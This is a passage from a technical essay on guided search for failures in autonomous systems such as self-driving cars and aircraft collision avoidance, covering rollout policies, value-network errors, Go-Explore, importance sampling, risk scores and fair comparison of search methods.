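$$\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid s]-V^*(s)\big)^2 .$$

The players in a rollout can make many mistakes without biasing the average result, as long as the mistakes cancel out. In an artificial game, one pair of players lost 0.1 and 0.2 points per move on average, while a weaker pair lost 0.5 each. After 50 moves each, the stronger pair's mistakes shift the average result by five points, while the weaker pair's mistakes cancel out. A single game between the weaker players is a noisier guide, but averaging many games reduces that noise, whereas it doesn't reduce the stronger pair's bias.

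Each policy was tested on a 5×5 Go board, both as a player and as the rollout policy in a simple search without a tree, which ran 100 simulations for every legal move. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Rollout policy | Rating when it plays alone | Rating inside the search |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 1,031 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20,000 games | 816 | 1,234 |
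| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1,159 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1,367 |

Between 20,000 and 100,000 training games, reinforcement learning made the policy a stronger player but worsened the search that used its rollouts. Silver and Tesauro think the policy became too predictable, so its rollouts covered too few of the ways a game could go. PPO carries the same risk in stress testing because it trains a policy to cause failures, not to rank branches correctly.

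In Go, one player's mistakes in a rollout offset the other's. This balance does not carry over directly to adaptive stress testing (AST), where the search chooses all the disturbances and every mistake lowers the return. Rollouts can still rank branches correctly if the policy's mistakes lower the return by about the same amount in every branch, but the ranking goes wrong when the policy has learned to exploit some branches and not others.

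Suppose a rollout policy has learned to make a pedestrian step out early. Its rollouts end in a collision 98% of the time if the pedestrian starts walking but only 5% of the time if the pedestrian waits, even though the most likely collision requires waiting. Random rollouts lack this bias and might end in a collision 1% of the time if the pedestrian walks and 3% if the pedestrian waits, which ranks the two branches correctly. But the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 400 random rollouts per branch, which is more than most branches ever get.

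A rollout policy that causes a failure from almost any state can also mislead the search. If every branch leads to a failure, the search can rank them only by likelihood. When the tree sets the first few disturbances and the policy sets the other 45, those likelihoods depend mostly on the policy, so a poor early disturbance may look as good as a sensible one.

Training for balance also takes a lot of computation. Silver and Tesauro estimated $V^*$ for each training position with 10,000 simulations from another Go program. At 50 seconds per episode, 10,000 simulations would take almost six days for a single state. Huang, Coulom and Lin (2010), in *CG2010 Simulation Balancing*, applied the method to 9×9 Go and had their program analyse the positions itself. This removes the need for an outside expert, but the program must still do the analysis.

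Random rollouts can therefore be a reasonable choice even when better-informed ones are available. *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2017) reports that better-informed rollouts often produce worse agents. It also presents evidence that uniformly random rollouts rank actions correctly under certain smoothness conditions. Failure-search problems often lack that smoothness, as in the flight-planning tests, and neither kind of rollout should then be trusted without checks.

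### When miss distance points the wrong way

Miss distance can favour the wrong branch even if every rollout measures it correctly. At the crosswalk, the car brakes for a pedestrian who walks steadily into the road, and might stop one metre away. If the pedestrian waits at the kerb, the car drives past and is about 21 m beyond the crosswalk after five seconds. With a penalty of 10,000 points per metre of distance at the end of the episode, walking scores 200,000 points higher than waiting. But the car ignores people until they step into the road, so the fault appears only if the pedestrian waits and then steps out late.

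Using the smallest distance at any time in the episode would help. If the car passes the waiting pedestrian at two metres, the gap between the two branches shrinks to 10,000 points. But the branch with the closer stop still scores higher, and the search still has to find the late step by chance.

A more drastic remedy is to search without miss distance, which Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tested at the crosswalk in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. If all misses receive the same penalty, the search can rank them only by the likelihood of their disturbances. It then favours ordinary behaviour, which leads it away from the failures of a mature system. They criticise the likelihood term for this, not miss distance, so their experiment shows the effect of having no distance to follow rather than the harm done by a misleading one.

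Go-Explore, originally a method for video games with very rare rewards, keeps a pool of points from which to start new rollouts. The version for AST identifies each point by its time step and a rounded value of the last disturbance, so it does not need the simulator's state. It picks a point at random, favoring those with high value estimates and those it has rarely used, then replays the stored disturbances that lead there and continues with random ones. If two points have the same value estimate, it is about three times as likely to pick one that has never started a rollout as one that has started a single rollout.

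The table shows which methods found a collision within 100 batches. The pedestrian's position is the distance from the middle of the car's lane.

| Pedestrian's position | Steps per episode | Miss distance in the reward | Reinforcement learning | MCTS | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 50 | yes | found | found | found |
| 6 m | 50 | no | none | found | found |
| 6 m | 100 | no | none | none | found |

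Only Go-Explore found a collision in the longest episodes. Comparing the first two rows does not isolate the effect of miss distance, because the pedestrian also starts farther away and an average disturbance no longer causes a collision. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison, since both cover five seconds and differ only in step length.

Random rollouts get weaker as the steps get shorter. If each step has an independent random acceleration, twice as many steps of half the length typically change the pedestrian's speed by about 29% less, because more of the accelerations cancel out. Go-Explore can start from a point late in the episode and add to the progress already made, while the MCTS tree covers only the first few steps and leaves the rest to a rollout. That probably explains much of the difference, though Koren and Kochenderfer seem to report only one run for each method.

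Go-Explore was not better overall, because it found the least likely failures in the easiest scenario and less likely failures than MCTS in the second. Koren and Kochenderfer then used the backward algorithm to improve every failure, which worked in all cases but used batches ten times as large as those in the original search. A tester who suspects that miss distance is misleading could run Go-Explore to find a failure, then apply the backward algorithm only if that failure looks too unlikely.

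### Finding the same failure repeatedly

Once the search has found a failure, the same guidance steers it toward similar ones. Koren and colleagues warn that AST is "susceptible to local convergence", and the duplicate waypoints in the flight-planning search are an example. A learned guide can make this worse. If the search finds nine collisions of one type and one of another, the next network trains mostly on the common type and proposes it more often, so the search finds even more examples of it.

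Corso and colleagues measured the problem with MCTS in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. They looked for the 25 best failures, defining a failure as the lead car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. All 25 were of the same type, with a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped.

They then added a reward for failures that differ from those already found. To compare two paths, the program divides each into $n$ segments, finds the centres $c^i$ of the segments, and averages the distances between corresponding centres:

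$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert c_1^i-c_2^i\rVert .$$

The search rewards a new failure with $\gamma$ times its average distance from the best failures found so far, where $\gamma$ sets the weight given to variety. The number of iterations stayed the same.

| Type of failure | Usual reward | With the reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
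| Car brakes too little and comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The changed reward turned up ten failures of the driving software that the usual reward had missed, with no more simulations. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) also reports more varied failures at a crosswalk after changing the reward for MCTS. Du and Driggs-Campbell both worked on the study by Corso and colleagues too, so this is not independent confirmation.

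The reward may lead the search to prefer an extremely unlikely failure simply because its path differs from earlier ones. If $\gamma$ is 10 and a path lies three metres from the earlier failures on average, the reward adds 30 points, enough to offset a log-likelihood that is 30 points lower. Distance between paths is also an imperfect measure of variety, since a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car from many directions and the failure is essentially the same.

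The bonus also changes during the search. The first collision of a type may receive a large bonus, and the tree keeps that return in its averages even after similar collisions receive little. The program can avoid this by recalculating stored returns whenever its list of best failures changes, which takes some computation but no new simulations.

### Errors outside the training data

A value network learns from the states that earlier searches reached, and a search for new failures deliberately goes elsewhere. More visits do not necessarily repair the errors it makes there. If all the network's predictions in some region share a bias $b$ and also have independent errors of size $\sigma$, the mean squared error of an average over $n$ predictions is

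$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.3, a typical error is 0.42 after one prediction and still 0.30 after 10,000.

Networks can mislead the search even in a program that plays Go better than any human. KataGo, one such program, combines tree search with a policy and value network, much as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat it. The attack leads KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. It worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million visits per move, 5,000 times as many as a stress test with 2,000 iterations. One of the researchers also learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

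KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training data, which made the attack harder but did not stop it. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added positions from that attack too, but a further version won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. These win rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

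These results overstate the danger for an ordinary stress test, in which no opponent is looking for the network's mistakes. They are still strong evidence that a very large search can leave a network's error uncorrected. A stress test that stops at the leaves and never runs a full rollout may also never reach a real outcome, whereas every game of Go ends with one.

An update to the system under test can make a value network unreliable. Suppose the developers make the car slow down for people standing at the kerb. The old network still predicts collisions when someone steps out late, so the search keeps simulating those cases until the results show that the fault is gone. If the new braking rule causes a different fault, that fault was not in the network's training data, and the network may give it a value close to zero. The delayed-branch problem then occurs in the part of the system that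 has changed.

### What the remedies cost

Several remedies use the same number of simulations but allocate them differently. The table uses the earlier example of 2,000 iterations, 50-step episodes and new nodes six steps from the start. In that example, a search takes 12,000 simulator steps if a network scores the leaves.

| Remedy | Extra simulator steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tenth of the rollouts from the disturbance model | 0 | misses very rare failures |
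| Add noise to the network's prior | 0 | weak when there are many branches |
| Reward different failures | 0 | can favour unlikely ones |
| Run a real rollout from 100 leaves where several networks disagree | 4,400 | misses errors that the networks share |
| Run a real rollout from every tenth leaf | 8,800 | rarely checks neglected branches |
| Retrain on 20,000 new episodes | 1,000,000 | may not cover the next fault |

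Mixing in the disturbance model gives 200 ordinary random rollouts. The chance that at least one of them fails is 98% if the failure rate is one in 50, but only about 3% if it is one in 5,700. The program should choose between the learned policy and the disturbance model once per rollout. If it instead switched to the disturbance model with 10% probability at each step, only 1% of 44-step rollouts would follow the learned policy throughout.

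Adding noise to the prior works very well in the example with two branches. If the program mixes three parts of the network's prior with one part of an even split, B's prior rises from 0.01 to 0.13, and PUCT returns to B after about 90 visits instead of 11,800. With 20 branches, the even split adds much less to B's prior, and PUCT takes about 3,000 visits to return to it. AlphaZero adds its noise only at the root, so the noise does not help the search return to a neglected branch deeper in the tree.

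Real rollouts are the most direct check on a value network, but they are better at exposing predictions that are too high than ones that are too low. Suppose the network predicts a 90% chance of failure for a branch where only 2% of rollouts end in failure. After 100 visits, the program has run about ten real rollouts there, and most likely none has ended in failure, which would be nearly impossible if the prediction were right. A branch with a prediction that is too low may get only one or two visits and no real rollouts. Choosing some of the leaves for real rollouts evenly across the tree, regardless of visit counts, would cover such branches with the same amount of computation.

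A tester can use an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, to find where such checks are most useful, then run real rollouts where the networks' predictions differ most. Training five networks on the same episodes takes more computation than training one, but no more simulations. If none of those episodes contained a certain kind of failure, though, all five networks may make the same prediction that it cannot happen.

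Retraining takes ten times as many simulator steps as a complete search with full rollouts, so it makes sense to check first whether it is necessary. After an update, the tester can run 200 new episodes, or 10,000 simulator steps, and compare the results with the network's predictions. Half of the episodes should use random disturbances, because the old policy would mostly lead back to faults already found. If the network predicts an average failure probability of 20% but only ten episodes fail instead of the expected 40, its predictions are out of date.

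## What does a guided search say about how safe the system is?

A search produces a list of failing paths, which may be empty, and a count of failed episodes. Neither gives the probability of an accident, which a regulator or an insurer usually wants.

### When the search finds a failure

A single failing path, replayed from start to finish, proves that the simulated system can fail, however the search found it. Whether the real system can fail in the same way depends on how well the simulator reproduces it and on whether the disturbances and starting position can occur in practice. In one of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft start by flying away from each other while already turning towards each other. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear how the aircraft would have got into this position and whether aircraft can generally reach such a position.

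The likelihood of a failing path helps to rank it against other paths, but it is a probability density, not a probability, so its value depends on the units. In an episode of 50 steps with one Gaussian disturbance per step and a standard deviation of 1, the most likely path has no disturbance at any step and a density of about $10^{-20}$. If the disturbances are measured in units ten times as large, the same path has a density of about $10^{30}$. So the density of $5.3\times10^{-18}$ for one of the near mid-air collisions does not mean that it would happen once in $10^{17}$ flights.

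### When the search finds nothing

As Lee and colleagues note, a search that finds no failures may simply have missed one. How much this result should reassure a tester depends on how often the search finds failures that exist. If a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure is reachable, and the search finds reachable failures 90% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to 9%. If the search finds them 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

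Nobody knows that detection rate for a new system. A tester can roughly estimate it by planting faults, such as a delay in the car's brakes, and counting how many the search finds. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

Random simulation allows a firmer conclusion, because independent runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure probability. In each aircraft search, about 320 of the 2,000 episodes are runs of this kind, which begin with a new seed at the root and are fully random. Earlier results do not influence them, because their number depends only on the visit count. If none of them fails, the failure probability from that starting position is below about 1 in 107, at the 95% confidence level. The other 1,680 or so episodes cannot tighten this limit in the same way, because earlier results determined where they went.

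### From a search failure rate to a probability

When the search works well, the fraction of its episodes that end in failure is much higher than the system's failure probability. In the highway stopping task, about 2% of random episodes failed, while nearly all episodes with learned rollouts did, even though the car was the same.

Even the true probability of failure depends on the conditions as well as the system. In the official tests that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X had a near collision in 0.017% of nearly six million encounters from one model of air traffic, and in 1.9% of 100,000 encounters from another set, a rate more than 100 times as high.

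Random simulation estimates such a probability directly, but slowly. If $n$ runs each fail with a small probability $P$, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{nP}$, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 0.017%, that means about 570,000 encounters, or 11 months of computing at 50 seconds each. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, puts the requirement for airplane-level safety at five years of 16 parallel simulations.

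Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common and then correcting for it. The program draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ of its own choosing and multiplies each failure by the probability of its path under the disturbance model, divided by its probability under $q$:

$$P_{\text{fail}}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i\text{ causes a failure}\}.$$

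At the crosswalk, imagine that a pedestrian steps out late in one episode out of 1,000, that 40% of these episodes end in a collision, and that no others do. The true failure probability is 0.0004. A search that makes the pedestrian step out late half the time would produce about 200 collisions in 1,000 episodes, a search failure rate of 20%. Each collision has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the estimate is

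$$\frac{200\times0.002}{1000}=0.0004 .$$

The typical error is about 6%. Random simulation would need 625,000 episodes to match it.

The correction works only if the search also samples the other ways to fail. A second kind of collision, in which the pedestrian stops in the middle of the road, might have a probability of 0.002 under the disturbance model but occur in only one of every 10,000 search episodes. The true failure probability would then be 0.0024. About nine times out of ten, 1,000 episodes would contain no collision of this kind, so the estimate would stay near 0.0004, a sixth of the true value, and the error couldn't be detected from the sample. If one such collision appeared, its weight would be 20 and the estimate would jump to about 0.02, more than eight times too high.

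Drawing a tenth of all episodes entirely from the disturbance model limits this damage. Any path is then sampled with at least a tenth of its natural probability, so no weight can exceed ten. But the search would still miss the second kind of collision in about three out of four attempts.

### Why a tree has no simple sampling probability

To use these weights, the program has to know how likely it was to draw each path. A tree search with UCT always takes the branch with the highest score. Given the results so far, that branch has a probability of one and all others zero, so the branches it passed over have no useful weights. Returning to a branch also repeats exactly the same disturbance, which a continuous disturbance model would practically never do.

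The share of visits that went to a branch is a poor substitute, because those visits depended on earlier results. Averaging the branches' failure rates does not remove the problem either. Suppose a rule runs each branch once, and a second time only if the first run failed. If every run has a 50% chance of failure, half of the branches end with a recorded rate of zero and the other half average 75%. The overall average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because the second run tends to lower the recorded rate of branches that failed at first, while branches that succeeded at first are never run again and stay at zero.

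The weights remain valid even when the search changes as it learns, if the program draws each disturbance at random, gives every possible disturbance some chance, and records the probabilities it used at the time. A tree search could meet these conditions by choosing high-scoring branches more often but not always, and by drawing new disturbances near the stored ones instead of repeating them exactly. It would then run more simulations on low-scoring branches, which is a disadvantage if the tester only wants one likely failure.

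### Methods built for estimation

Corso and colleagues call failure probability estimation important for acceptance and certification. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers it alongside falsification. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, applied the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, both to find sequences of observation errors that lead to a collision and to estimate their probability.

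The best sampling distribution comes from the exact chance-of-failure function $v$, because it produces only failures, in their natural proportions. The weight of each step is then $v(s)/v(s')$. When these weights are multiplied over a whole path, everything cancels except $v(s_0)$, the failure probability from the start. A single episode would therefore give the exact failure probability, but the program would need $v$ to run it, and $v$ already includes that probability.

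Adaptive importance sampling approaches this distribution in stages. The program draws a batch of paths, weights them, and moves its sampling distribution towards the failures with the largest weights before drawing the next batch. Population Monte Carlo is one such method, and it also works when the simulator's only output is whether a run failed.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can be the starting point for the sampling distribution. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino) describes a method that learns a policy for causing failures, builds a sampling distribution from it, and weights the resulting failures by $p/q$. A policy network suits this better than a tree because it already outputs a probability for every disturbance. The danger, as in the crosswalk example, is that a policy that has settled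 on one kind of failure leaves out the others.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* describes a method that needs few simulations because it estimates the probability on a surrogate. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. In each round, the program adds three new simulations. It runs one where the prediction is most uncertain and one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, with likely conditions favoured in both cases. It draws the third from the predicted failure region, in proportion to the disturbance model. For a system with two inputs, it finally lays a grid of 250,000 points over the input space and calculates

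$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\hat g(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)},$$

where $\hat g$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 otherwise. The real simulator never has to run the grid points.

The main case study was a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and a failure meant the network missed the runway. The search varied only the approach angle and the distance to the runway. When the paper was published in 2023, the method was already supporting the certification of machine learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

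On a test problem built to resemble the runway detector, the method had a smaller error than random simulation or population Monte Carlo. Random simulation gave no estimate with a stated budget of 252,500 samples. The nearest failure in that problem lies about 5.5 standard deviations from the centre of the disturbance model, so the chance of drawing even one failure in that many samples was about 1%.

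The method is hard to apply to the searches in which AST uses a tree. With 50 steps and only ten possible values per step, a grid would have $10^{50}$ points. The time to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of simulations. The estimate also omits any failures that the surrogate misses.

For systems with random outcomes, the method drops the grid and weights the real simulation results. This requires a sampling probability for each point, so one version of the method draws points at random instead of taking the highest-scoring one. A tree search would need the same change.

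### A risk score built from search results

In their 2021 study, Moss and colleagues compared driving systems by combining seven measures from the search results into a single risk score. Four describe the closing speed at impact: its average, its maximum, the speed that only a chosen share of collisions exceeds, and the average among the collisions that exceed that speed. The other three are the rate of failures in the search, the highest likelihood of a failure, and the ease of finding the first failure. They defined ease as $(N-F)/N$, where $F$ is the episode of the first failure and $N$ is the number of episodes. They plotted the seven values on the spokes of a circular chart and used the enclosed area as the score, so a larger area means more risk.

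| Driving system | Episodes that fail (%) | Average closing speed | Score with failure measures weighted by 10 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 87.7 | 1.05 | 74.3 | 13.2 |
| Princeton model | 71.6 | 0.93 | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| Planning system | 33.1 | 2.46 | 39.0 | 22.9 |

The planning system is the safest of the three with one set of weights and the riskiest with the other. Moss and colleagues deliberately left it untuned to illustrate this conflict, which they present as an example of why developers and policy makers should control the weights. Choosing weights is difficult when the measures have no common scale. The area of a radar chart depends on the products of neighbouring values, so the order of the spokes affects the score. Expressing speeds in a unit half as large would double four of the seven values and quadruple three of the seven products.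 Moss and colleagues suggest normalising the measures in future work. They also call the search failure rate a "biased" probability of failure.

The three failure measures also have problems. Ease hardly distinguishes between systems, since a first failure at episode 1 scores 0.999 and one at episode 50 scores 0.95. The chart uses the likelihood rather than its logarithm, so a typical best log-likelihood of −257 becomes about $10^{-111}$ and contributes effectively nothing. In the highway stopping scenario, however, densities can exceed one, which probably explains why the Intelligent Driver Model scores 72.7 there and no more than 28 in any other scenario. The likelihoods also aren't directly comparable across driving systems, because each system had its own model of sensor errors.

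The speed measures also depend on the search, because they describe the collisions it produced, which may be many copies of one type, rather than those that would occur on the road. A score with a clear meaning would multiply the failure probability by the average severity of naturally occurring failures. Estimating either factor requires random simulation or importance weights.

Search failure rates may still be useful for comparing systems. If two systems face the same search with the same number of episodes, the one that fails less often was harder to break and is probably safer. ACAS X did better than TCAS in both the aircraft searches and the large random simulations, which supports this reasoning.

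Those searches used random rollouts, which favour neither system. A learned guide may find failures more easily in one system than in another. Suppose one car fails in 1% of ordinary drives and another in 2%, but training finds a reliable way to crash only the first. During the search, the first car could fail 95% of the time and the second 30%, even though the first is safer in ordinary driving. The planning system's low failure rate in the 2021 study may therefore mean that it drives more safely, or that the learned guide had not found its weaknesses. A tester could investigate this by training a guide on each system, running every guide against every system, and checking whether further training still raises the failure rates.

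Random simulation would be a better check when the simulator is as fast as the one in that study. About 2,700 drives per system would separate failure rates of 1% and 2% by three standard errors. Even on the highway merge, where only 0.16% of random episodes failed with the Intelligent Driver Model, about 62,000 episodes would estimate the rate to within 10%.

### Comparing search methods fairly

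Comparing search methods requires different evidence from comparing driving systems. The comparison should count every simulator step a method used, including those for training networks, generating data for surrogates and tuning settings, and give the baseline the same total. Step counts are comparable across computers, but they leave out the work of maintaining a tree or training a network, so a good comparison also reports computing time. It should also show the best failure found after different amounts of work, because a method that is ahead after 100,000 steps may have been behind after 10,000.

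The more the results vary between random seeds, the more seeds the experiment should use. On the head-on turn, the search failure rate of MCTS had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across five seeds. It would take about 52 seeds to reduce the standard error of the average to three points. The results should also include runs that find no failure. If three searches find their first failure at episodes 10, 20 and 900, and two find none in 1,000, the average of the successful runs is 310, while the median of all five is 900.

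A count of failures should come with a count of distinct types, using a grouping rule that the tester fixed before seeing the results. Otherwise, 25 versions of a pedestrian walking up to a stopped car count as 25 discoveries. Each failure's likelihood should come from the same disturbance model and cover the whole path, including the rollout steps. The full distribution of likelihoods is more informative than the highest likelihood, which tends to rise with the number of failures found.

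Some of the tests should have a known answer. The 2023 Bayesian study used artificial problems with a known failure probability, so it could measure the error of each estimate. For search methods, the equivalent is a simulator with planted faults and a known path to each. Some of those faults should be reachable only by first moving away from a collision.
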